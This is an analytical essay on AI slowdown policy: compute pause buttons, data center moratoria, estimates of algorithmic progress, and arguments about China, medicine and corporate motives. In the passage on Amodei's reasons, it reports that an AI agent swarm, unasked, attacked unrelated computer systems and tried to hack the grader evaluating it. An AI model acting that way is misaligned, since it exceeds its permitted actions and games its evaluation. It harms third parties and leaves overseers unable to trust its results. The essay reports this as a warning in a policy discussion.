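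It also assumes that running a model is safer than training one. Ansari doubts that this will remain true, because developers can make a finished model more capable by giving it more compute for each problem. If an existing model may have begun to act dangerously, keeping it running would allow the danger to continue. Buterin's complete stop suits that emergency better, while Krueger's chips suit a long pause meant to prevent the next model.

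A compromise would exempt hospitals and other essential services, but Buterin feared that once exemptions began, armies would get them too. Organizations could prepare by keeping smaller models on their own ordinary computers, as some keep generators for power cuts.

### Deciding when to press

Buterin would use the button if there were early signs that an AI close to superintelligence was acting in ways that could lead to catastrophe. He didn't say which signs would count or who would judge them. Because the bodies sign weekly, the machines could run for six more days if the evidence appeared a day after a signing, and governments would have to order the most worrying clusters to shut down in the meantime.

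In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) prefer a measurable limit. Their "Compute Pause Button" would block training runs that use more than a set number of calculations. They mention figures from existing regulatory proposals, such as 10²⁵ calculations for a training run and 10²⁰ per second for a cluster. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10²⁵ calculations in about 28 hours. Experts would revise the limit as developers learned to do more with less compute.

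A fixed compute limit is harder to dispute than a warning sign, and it can prevent a dangerous model from being built. But it would also block harmless models and do nothing about a model below the limit that began to misbehave. Al Ramiah and colleagues chose compute because safety tests can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. The bodies Buterin proposes would have the same trouble recognising an emergency.

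People can support having a way to cut computing power without agreeing on when to use it. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that in July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, asked the US government for tools to slow AI if that became necessary. Because such tools take years to develop, anyone who waits for a clear warning before starting work on them will probably be too late.

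### How the button compares with a moratorium

In his answer to Sanders, Buterin treated the pause button as the more useful alternative to a construction moratorium. They would work quite differently:

| | Pause button | Construction moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Within about a week of a missed signature | Gradually, as planned data centers fail to open |
| Existing data centers | Those with the trusted chip stop | Keep running |
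| Main cost | Small until someone uses it, then most AI services | Delayed or lost investment from the start |
| Reversal | Days, if all three bodies sign again | Months or years, because construction has to restart |
| Who decides | Three international bodies, any of which can stop the machines | Towns, states or a national legislature |

The button is technically easy to reverse, but data center owners wouldn't recover the money lost during the stop. Suppose 65% of a $50 billion data center's cost went into servers and networking equipment that lasts six years. That equipment would lose about $5.4 billion of its value during a one-year stop, before counting lost sales. A moratorium avoids this loss by leaving existing equipment running, but it can't help if a dangerous model is already running. Its practical advantage is that legislators can pass one now, while the button still needs years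 of engineering and an international agreement.

In 2026, slower construction would probably have made the button easier to build, because chips with the feature did not yet exist and every new data center added more chips without it. If the first suitable chips were three years away and the world's AI compute tripled each year, there would be 27 times as much compute to find and register by then. If it grew by half each year, there would be 3.4 times as much.

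Once chips that allowed such a cut were on sale, slow growth in computing power would become a disadvantage, because those chips would take longer to make up most of the total. If all new chips allowed the cut and nobody retired the old ones, a 90% cut would become possible when total computing power had grown tenfold. That would take about two years if computing power tripled each year and nearly six if it grew by 50% a year. Governments could shorten the wait by requiring companies to replace old chips in existing buildings, which a ban on new data centers would not prevent.

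## Would building fewer data centers slow AI progress?

Building fewer data centers would probably slow AI progress, but only a little if the cuts were the size that voters and lenders were threatening in late 2026. Better methods could make up for a modest shortage of chips within weeks or months. A very large cut could delay progress by years, mainly because researchers need chips to find better methods.

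### Training, experiments and users

AI companies use compute to train the models they intend to release, to run experiments on how to train better ones, and to run finished models for users. Many of the experiments are small training runs in which researchers test a change before using it in an expensive model.

The final training run for an AI model can account for a small share of a company's compute spending. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train, including some that advanced the frontier. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might reach 40% of that in training. At that rate, 32,000 H100s would finish a 10²⁶ run in 90 days, and at $2 per chip per hour the run would cost about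 $139 million. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The run would cost about 1.4% of that.

Anthropic trains several models a year, and its largest may well exceed 10²⁶. Vladimir Nesov noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion of Kaplan's figures, that the word "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. But even a run ten times as large would take only about 14% of one quarter's spending. Users and experiments probably account for most of the rest.

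A company that ran short of chips would probably start with the users who pay least, and could tighten their usage limits, slow their answers or raise prices. It would have good reason to protect the final training run, which takes fairly little compute and produces its next product. Experiments fall between the two in priority. A company afraid of losing customers to a rival might cut experiments sooner than it should, because customers notice a slow chatbot the same day but nobody outside the company notices an experiment that never ran. Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to see how labs allocate their compute.

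### How much progress comes from better methods

Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve the same ability with less compute, has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Researchers combine physical compute and better methods in a measure called effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. A company with four times as many chips and methods that need a sixth as much compute has 24 times the effective compute.

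*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated the gains from methods at about sixfold a year. Most AI tests become too easy within a few years, so it is hard to compare old and new models directly. The paper puts models and tests on a single scale of ability and difficulty to compare models that never took the same test.

Compute has been growing at a similar pace. Spending on it rises about 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI, according to Josh You. Spending is a rough measure of compute, since newer chips do more per dollar while shortages push prices up. If compute grows as fast as spending, Anthropic's effective compute grows about 24-fold a year, and better methods account for 56% of that growth (ln 6 ÷ ln 24). At OpenAI's rate, the share is 62%. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that algorithmic progress makes up perhaps 60% or 80% of the total.

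The sixfold figure is far from settled. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They found a 12-fold gain in efficiency from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better model recipes. If the two multiply, the total gain is 44-fold in six years, or only about 1.9-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. It cites an older figure of 3-fold a year for 2012–2023, but finds 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023–2025 by tracking the least compute that any model needed to reach a given ability. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that this result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers had used a great deal of compute to compensate for poor methods. Later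 models could therefore beat them with far less compute, even without any remarkable advance.

Patel and Han's low figure may be an underestimate because their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶, and some methods help more as models grow. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older LSTM design grows with scale. Small experiments can miss much of this kind of gain. Sixfold is a reasonable middle estimate.

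Some of the clearest evidence that methods matter comes from models whose basic training went equally well. Companies train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text, and engineers measure its average error, called the loss. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as coding and mathematics and receives rewards for success. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports a bigger jump at OpenAI, from 127 for GPT-4o to 149 for o3, again with roughly the same loss.

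These gains still required compute, both for reinforcement learning and for running the resulting models, which often work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress on three of four measures was two to three times faster among these reasoning models than among others. The speedup came over the same few months as heavier reinforcement learning and more compute for each answer. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. With fewer chips, a company could still train a reasoning model, but it couldn't let as many people use it at full strength.

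Pretraining progress sped up in 2026. OpenAI published the log-perplexity, a form of pretraining loss, of 13 models on its own computer code. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. This means that perplexity fell by about 2% a year before February and about 14% a year afterwards.

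It isn't clear how much of this came from new methods. The LessWrong writer gw argued in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once, with plenty of spare compute. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. General measures of capability sped up much less than the loss did.

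A study inside Anthropic gives better evidence that progress no longer depends mainly on bigger training runs. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks there and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Their estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times if other labs' models are included.

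METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. A shortage of chips for experiments would be such a bottleneck, but readers can't check how METR ruled it out. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

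### How quickly could methods replace missing chips?

Suppose governments cut a company's compute by a factor of k overnight and hold it there, while its methods keep improving g-fold a year. Its effective compute drops to 1/k of the old level and grows to gᵗ/k of that level after t years. It reaches the old level when gᵗ = k, which takes ln k ÷ ln g years.

At g = 6, the company recovers from a 10-fold cut in 1.3 years (2.30 ÷ 1.79) and from a 100-fold cut in 2.6 years. Those are the two ends of the reduction that Buterin thought feasible. Other rates give quite different answers:

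| Yearly gain from methods | Where the rate comes from | Years to recover from a 10-fold cut | From a 100-fold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | Patel and Han's small models | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| 3-fold | Older estimate for 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 16-fold | MIRI's lower figure | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 36-fold | Ho and colleagues' rate, doubled in speed | 0.6 | 1.3 |

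The last row applies METR's finding at Anthropic to methods alone. If two years of sixfold gains arrive in one year, the yearly gain is 6 × 6 = 36-fold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the pace of progress in methods must have more than doubled, perhaps rising 2.5 to 3 times, because effective compute depends on two things and the other didn't speed up.

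When the company recovers from a 10-fold cut after 1.3 years, it has only returned to where it began, so it is 1.3 years behind where it would have been without the cut. It keeps falling further behind while the cut lasts, because it gains 6-fold a year instead of 24-fold. But a cut doesn't erase existing models, so people could keep running the strongest of them for fewer users, and researchers could keep improving them.

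Slowing the build-out is milder than cutting compute, because compute still grows. At current rates, with compute growing 4-fold a year and methods improving 6-fold, a 1,000-fold gain in effective compute takes 2.2 years (ln 1,000 ÷ ln 24). If compute only doubled each year, the same gain would take 2.8 years, a delay of about seven months. Even if the world's compute stopped growing, it would take 3.9 years.

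The slowdown that investors feared in November 2026 was much smaller. UBS thought pauses could threaten around 30% of the US capacity due in 2028. Suppose the whole world, not just the US, lost 30% of that year's new compute. If total compute would otherwise have tripled, it would grow 2.4-fold, to four fifths of what it would have been. Methods improving 6-fold a year would make up that difference in about six weeks. Losing 30% of new compute three years in a row would widen the gap to almost 2-fold, which would take about four and a half months to close.

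### Experiments need chips too

All of these calculations make the doubtful assumption that methods keep improving at the same rate when chips are scarce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes large-scale research progress as mostly a matter of tools and resources, which determine how many experiments researchers can run and how soon they get results. It also lists a sudden drop in the supply of compute or electricity as something that would slow progress, although it describes a stall as unlikely.

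Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes this more precise with a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress in methods ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Labor includes work by both people and AI. If a company has the same researchers but a tenth of the compute for experiments, methods improve at 10^−0.45, or about 35%, of the old speed. Progress doesn't fall by nine tenths because researchers can drop the least promising experiments first. But a 6-fold yearly gain becomes a 1.9-fold gain, which changes the delays a great deal:

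| Event | Delay if methods are unaffected | Delay if experiments shrink too |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold cut | 1.3 years | 3.6 years |
| 100-fold cut | 2.6 years | 20 years |
| Compute grows 2-fold a year instead of 4-fold, until a 1,000-fold gain | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

For the two cuts, the right-hand column assumes that experiments shrink in the same proportion as everything else and that methods then improve at a constant, slower rate. The last row needs another assumption, because good ideas get harder to find and researchers need growing resources to keep up the pace. If labor and experiment compute both grow 4-fold a year and produce 6-fold better methods, then halving compute growth to 2-fold slows growth in the combined inputs to 2.9-fold. If the ratio of output growth to input growth stays the same, methods improve about 4-fold a year.

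The 20-year figure shouldn't be taken literally, because nobody has tested the formula on a 100-fold cut. A company facing one would reorganise its research entirely, and could turn away users to protect its experiments. The formula is more trustworthy for small changes, where applying it makes little difference to the estimate. If the world lost a fifth of its compute, as in the example based on UBS's estimate, recovery would take seven weeks instead of six.

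Tadepalli uses the formula to dispute METR's claim that AI help accounts for 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, so a company would buy more experiment compute to match. After accounting for that purchase, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI and concludes that the case for restricting research compute is stronger. One could credit AI with the effects of the purchase too, since AI caused it, but this hardly affects the argument about data centers, because without the extra chips the researchers would have had more ideas than they could test.

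AI labor could also replace some of the missing experiments. By the same formula, a company could offset a 10-fold cut in experiment compute with 6.6 times as much labor (10^(0.45 ÷ 0.55)). In the past, no company could multiply its good researchers that quickly. Cotra now estimates, very tentatively, that AI has made Anthropic's researchers about 10 times faster, and the company's staff informally estimate about 12 times. But AI labor also needs chips. If a 10-fold cut in compute also cut labor 10-fold, methods would improve at a tenth of the old speed, and recovery would take almost 13 years.

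The strongest argument against relying on fewer data centers is that progress might accelerate without any new chips if AI systems could do all the research on AI methods, because each improvement would make them better researchers. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Tom Davidson, 2026) describes models in which the outcome depends on a ratio, r, the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of the inputs to research. In these models, progress takes off within five to eight months of full automation if r is above 1, even with fixed hardware, but slows because of diminishing returns if r is below 1.

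Past estimates of r may be too high, because companies were scaling up their training runs while their methods improved. In Davidson's invented example, mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each piece of text, gives a 1.1-fold gain in a run of 10²⁰ operations but a 4-fold gain at 10²⁵. A researcher who credits the whole 4-fold gain to the idea is including some of the benefit of extra compute, which wouldn't be available if compute stopped growing. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, too often for this to distort the estimate much, so he doesn't expect it to prevent a takeoff. If he is right and r is above 1, a halt to construction would have to come well before full automation to do much good.

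### Building somewhere else

Developers can avoid a state's ban, as they can a suburb's, by building data centers elsewhere. Training is especially easy to move because no users are waiting for an instant reply.

Whether the ban reduces total compute depends on what is scarcest. If chips are scarcest, blocking a site mostly sends them elsewhere. If sites with power are scarcest, some chips will sit unused. Companies were short of both in late 2026, and slow grid connections delay projects abroad as well as in the United States. Moving a project also takes time. Suppose states block 30% of a year's new compute and developers rebuild two thirds of it elsewhere a year late. The lasting loss is then 10%, and in the earlier example, better methods would make that up in about two weeks instead of six.

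The national moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed would close most of these routes for American chips, but state and local bans close hardly any.

### Training on scattered chips

Companies could also avoid limits on large data centers by using several smaller ones. This looks easier if 10²⁶ operations are enough to train a model near the frontier. A company could perform that many operations in 90 days with 32,000 H100s, which would draw very roughly 32 megawatts. It could split them between two 16-megawatt buildings, each below the 25-megawatt limit that some Ohio towns adopted. Newer chips would need less power for the same work.

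Splitting ordinary training between buildings is difficult because the chips must exchange updates to the model after every small step. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, that is about 2 terabytes per step, which takes 160 seconds to send over a link of 100 gigabits per second. If each step takes 10 seconds of calculation, the chips would be idle 94% of the time. The buildings could instead train separate copies for 500 steps and then average them, which would reduce the idle time to about 3%, though the model may learn somewhat less from each step. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across buildings, because thousands of copies of the model can attempt problems independently and send back only their attempts and scores.

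Secret projects also become more plausible when training takes less compute. In the LessWrong discussion, backslashN called Anthropic's figures really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Nesov was less alarmed, guessing that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods developed since then save about two thirds of that, so a secret project would still need around 10²⁶ to match it. Such a project would also need the newest methods, which companies try to keep to themselves. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says most Claude models this year trained on under 10²⁶ FLOPs") reports that Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for regulating large developers' models from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations.

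Spreading chips across many buildings therefore weakens a limit on the size of buildings much more than a limit on the number of chips, because a company with half as many chips has half as much compute however many buildings it uses.

### A surge after construction resumes

A slowdown could also lead to faster progress later. Researchers would keep finding better methods while chips were scarce, and could apply them all at once to the new hardware when construction resumed. Anthropic raised a similar concern about limits on pretraining. As Lorica summarises it, labs could meanwhile get more out of reinforcement learning and look for better ways to train.

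For example, suppose compute stops growing for two years while methods continue to improve 6-fold a year. Effective compute grows 36-fold over those two years, instead of the usual 576-fold (24²). If companies then install enough chips in one year to return to the old trend, effective compute grows 384-fold in that year instead of 24-fold. They would make nearly two ordinary years of progress in one, though they would only reach the level they would have reached without the pause.

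Methods that work best in large models could make the jump even sharper. In Davidson's hypothetical example, an idea that seemed to offer only a 1.1-fold improvement during the pause could offer a 4-fold improvement once companies had bigger clusters.

If gw's explanation is right, OpenAI went through something like this in 2026. Perplexity barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, then fell quickly once OpenAI had spare compute to apply two years of research. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI had the chips all along and was struggling to use them for larger pretraining runs, whereas after a build-out slowdown someone would first have to make the chips. If TSMC and the memory makers kept producing and the chips piled up for lack of power, a surge could follow quickly. If they had cancelled new factories for lack of orders, compute would return to its old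 trend slowly or never. Scarce chips would also have limited experiments, so there would be fewer new methods to apply.

### From breaking ground to a finished model

Voters who block a data center today affect models that are still years away. Most projects due to open in 2027 were already under way when the new governors won, and Meta's sites in Louisiana and Texas won't open until 2028 and 2029. Once a building has power, the company has to install and test the chips. The largest training runs then take three or four months, according to outside estimates that gw cites, and reinforcement learning and safety tests follow. A data center that opens in the middle of 2028 might produce its first new model around the end of that year.

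The same delay applied to the growth in training compute in 2026. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* expected training compute to keep growing on trend until 2026, when companies would finish their first one-gigawatt campuses, such as OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas. Companies decided to build those campuses well before most voters had an opinion about data centers.

The effect of a delay depends on how soon very powerful AI arrives. Cotra wrote in November 2026 that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In that case, a moratorium passed in 2027 could have almost no effect, because the blocked sites would not have opened in time. If very powerful AI takes until the 2030s, the missing data centers would matter more, both for training and for the experiments that come before it.

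Lenders can act sooner than legislators. A bank can stop a half-built data center that already has its permits by withholding the next installment of a loan, and this could reduce the supply of compute in 2027.

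## Would a slowdown be a good thing?

A capability slowdown would probably be good if it applied to every leading developer and they used the extra time to make AI safer. Building fewer data centers is a worse way to get that time, because it doesn't require anyone to do safety work and can leave the companies with the most chips further ahead. Buterin also distrusts plans that rely on one or a few companies to decide when everyone else stops.

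### Time for safety research and law

Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He was persuaded partly because AI had been speeding up AI research since roughly the summer, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. He feared that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

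The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents, unasked, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the grader evaluating its work. The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could hijack computers across the entire internet.

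Buterin thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, he saw little use for the extra time, because that year's models could hardly act in the world or deceive anyone. Studying them for dangerous behavior would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave, so researchers can examine what went wrong and test remedies.

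Legislators also need time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and govern the pace of the strongest models. Congress could hardly write and test such rules in a few months.

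Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably to the September essay, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also supported slowing down, and Bill Gates did so in an August essay.

A skeptic can reply that a slowdown of a year or two is useless if the hard problems of AI safety take decades. Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risks very small, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If Mowshowitz is right to doubt it, the world needs a longer slowdown, but a short one would still be a start.

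### Pacing AI without building less

These proposals mostly concern a capability slowdown, and a company could follow them while building as many data centers as before. Amodei says pacing doesn't mean halting model training, and he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic's spending on computing power was still growing quickly.

Suppose a company has 100 units of research compute and uses 80 to make its models more capable and 20 to make them safer. If blocked data centers leave it with 50 units and it keeps the same split, capability research gets 40 and safety research gets 10. A rule that instead capped capability research at 40 units would slow it just as much, but would leave 60 units for safety work or for customers. If all 60 went to safety, the company could do six times as much safety research as it could with 10.

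However, data centers are much easier to check than experiments, since a company could label almost anything safety research. Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to help with this, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Voters can also stop a data center now, whereas a law on the pace of AI might take years. Someone who thinks no such law will pass in time could reasonably prefer to limit data centers, even though that is a cruder limit.

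### The argument about China

The most politically influential objection is that other countries won't slow down. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called for running as fast as possible, and President Trump warned that tighter safety rules could give China an edge. Nvidia sells the chips and so profits from a faster build-out, but people without that interest make the same argument. Amodei himself writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to seek safety agreements with China and keep its controls on chip exports.

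The time a one-sided slowdown can gain depends on the size of the lead. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and cut their pace by half, while Chinese developers continue at full speed. The Chinese catch up after 12 months. By then the Americans have made six months' worth of progress, so the most advanced AI is six months behind where it would have been. A gentler slowdown would take longer to use up the lead but would produce the same six-month delay. The year or two Amodei wants would therefore require a longer lead or China's cooperation.

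This example assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. Some critics accuse Chinese labs of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Buterin sympathizes with these labs and finds it hard to take the label "distillation attackers" seriously. But if distillation does help them, slower American progress would give them less to learn from, and the American lead would last longer.

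By November 2026 the US government was doing more than racing. Amodei noted that the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and that its Accord on Super Intelligence recommended measures similar to his embedded evaluators. A hotline is far less than a verifiable agreement to limit training, but it gives the two countries a reason to keep talking about accidents that would harm both.

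The China argument is stronger against local data center bans than against a negotiated slowdown. If American towns and states block data centers on their own, the United States may give up some of its lead in computing power and get nothing from China in return.

### Benefits and growth put off

Slowing down could lead to more deaths if AI is about to make medicine much better. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later.

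Suppose a one-year slowdown delays treatments that would save five million lives a year. With roughly eight billion people in the world, the slowdown would save as many lives, on average, as were lost to the delay if it lowered the chance of human extinction by one in 1,600. This counts only people alive today.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. Over half of them saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. If the chance of extinction alone were 10%, the slowdown would break even by removing just 1/160 of that risk. Someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 could not justify the slowdown even if it removed the risk entirely. The two sides could agree about the value of medicine and still disagree about slowing down, because they estimate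 the danger so differently. A slowdown could also raise the risk if it let a more careless developer get ahead.

The economic objection is more immediate. The increase in AI investment supplied about one percentage point of the US economy's 2.2% growth in the second quarter of 2026. If companies held their spending steady, growth would fall to about 1.2%, assuming nothing else made up the difference. If they cut spending by as much as they had been raising it, growth would fall to about 0.2%. A sudden halt could therefore bring the economy close to recession, even without counting shareholders' losses.

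This is a good reason to avoid a sudden halt, but a weaker reason to keep accelerating. Companies can't raise their spending at this rate forever, and a larger boom would leave more workers and lenders exposed when it ended. The gains from using AI have also been small so far. The Bank of England, which MacCarthy and Klaus quote, estimated that AI had added about 0.1–0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth since early 2024. This isn't directly comparable with the US figure, but it suggests that a gradual slowdown in construction would not immediately take away much of the productivity that AI provides.

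### Do the leading companies have other motives?

Critics suspect that AI companies want a slowdown for profit. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to pace it. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but he objects to letting the industry, especially its front-runner, police itself.

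Rules that apply to every developer can still protect large companies. Suppose testing and evaluators cost each developer $100 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so at that rate the rules would cost it about 0.2% of its yearly revenue, compared with 10% for a rival with yearly revenue of $1 billion. Legislators could reduce this advantage by applying the most expensive rules only to developers of the strongest models.

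The revenue figure comes from 瓦砾村夫's *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应* ("Dario says Anthropic could become the world's only company; Musk responds") (2026), which also shows how far the suspicion had gone by August. The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. This is hearsay, and Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, called it completely false and said that concentrated economic power was one of the company's biggest worries. Open-weight models caused a similar dispute. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accused the company of opposing a ban on them while wanting to ban everything that makes them good.

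Companies might also welcome a chance to spend less, since the build-out had sharply reduced the largest companies' spare cash. A company that cuts back alone may lose customers to its rivals, but if they all cut back together, each can save money without that risk. Competition law generally forbids rivals to make such agreements on their own. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. His plan doesn't limit construction, though, so it would be an indirect way to save money on data centers.

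Alexander rejects the idea of a corporate plot. He argues that researchers with no ties to the big companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. He also thinks such plots would be incredibly dumb. His first two points are good evidence that the leaders are sincere, but they don't rebut Karpf, who is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. A sincere executive can still propose rules that favor the company, perhaps without noticing, so governments should judge the rules separately from the motives.

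### Would slower construction produce more useful AI?

MacCarthy and Klaus make a case for slower construction that doesn't depend on AI being dangerous. They think existing models are capable enough for almost all normal business uses, and that companies now need to work out how to fit AI into their work, which could take decades. They borrow this view from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology". MacCarthy and Klaus also note that spending on Fable 5, Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, had leveled off at about 11% of revenue from the company's tools.

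On their account, OpenAI and Anthropic keep training larger models because they are caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Suppose each company earns $20 billion before training costs. A company that trains a new model while its rival holds back takes $15 billion of business from the rival. If both train, neither gains customers. The company's profit, in billions of dollars, would be:

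| The company's choice | Rival holds back | Rival trains |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 20 | 5 |
| Train, at a cost of $10 billion | 25 | 10 |
| Train, at a cost of $16 billion | 19 | 4 |

When training a new model costs $10 billion, each company earns more by training one, whether or not its rival does. Both therefore train and earn $10 billion each, although they would have earned $20 billion each if neither had trained. If a shortage of data centers raises the cost to $16 billion, each company earns more by holding back, whatever its rival does, and the race stops. The threshold is $15 billion, the value of the business that a new model can win. A shortage that raised the cost to only $14 billion would make both companies poorer without ending the race.

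MacCarthy and Klaus hope that developers would then use their chips for inference, which brings in the revenue. But inference often runs on the same kinds of chips as training, so a shortage would make it more expensive too. The final training run can also be a small part of a developer's spending on compute, so skipping it might not save much.

MacCarthy and Klaus's claim that training brings ever smaller improvements is hard to reconcile with the progress made in 2026. OpenAI's pretraining progress sped up that year, and Buterin contrasts the chatbots of 2024 with the proof two years later of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. If AI is improving this quickly, a slowdown has a bigger downside than MacCarthy and Klaus suppose, because it would delay more than minor refinements. But rapid progress also strengthens the safety argument for slowing down.

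They also doubt that turning to useful applications would succeed as a business. Slower construction may keep developers from wasting money, but it can't create customers for them. Companies are moving some work to cheaper open-weight models, and Goldman Sachs has banned employees who aren't engineers from using advanced AI tools. The valuation Anthropic sought in its share sale fell from $2 trillion to between $1.3 trillion and $1.5 trillion.

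### Plan C and the power to stop others

Buterin's late November essay concerns a slowdown that the AI companies would run themselves. Scott Alexander wanted to keep this option, plan C, available if better ones fail. As Buterin summarises it, plan C has four steps:

1. Companies that take alignment seriously, meaning that they try to give AI human values, race to widen their lead over those that don't.
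2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, the careful companies pause together. There may be only one of them.
3. They devote themselves to making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last possible moment before the less careful companies catch up.

In Buterin's four steps, the careful companies restrain only themselves. EconoTimes describes a more ambitious version, in which the leading labs would push for a worldwide halt and later distribute the gains. A company that could make the rest of the world stop would have a power that no government has now, and it would have gained it by building the technology faster than anyone else.

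Buterin bases his moral objection on a distinction from Alexander's own earlier writing between asymmetric weapons, which work better for people who are in the right, and symmetric ones, which work equally well for anyone. Violence is symmetric, but honest debate is asymmetric because it is easier to find good evidence for something true. Buterin considers plan C the exact opposite of Alexander's ideals because a company with bad values can also race, and it will probably believe that it is the good one. He thinks many human conflicts are between two sides with equally good reasons to believe they are right, so a rule that lets whoever feels certain take control would do great damage if everyone followed it.

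Buterin also has practical objections. According to EconoTimes, he doubts that developers know how to align a very powerful system or can separate its abilities from its safety. Pressure to keep the lead would reward secrecy and could shrink the group of people the leaders trust.

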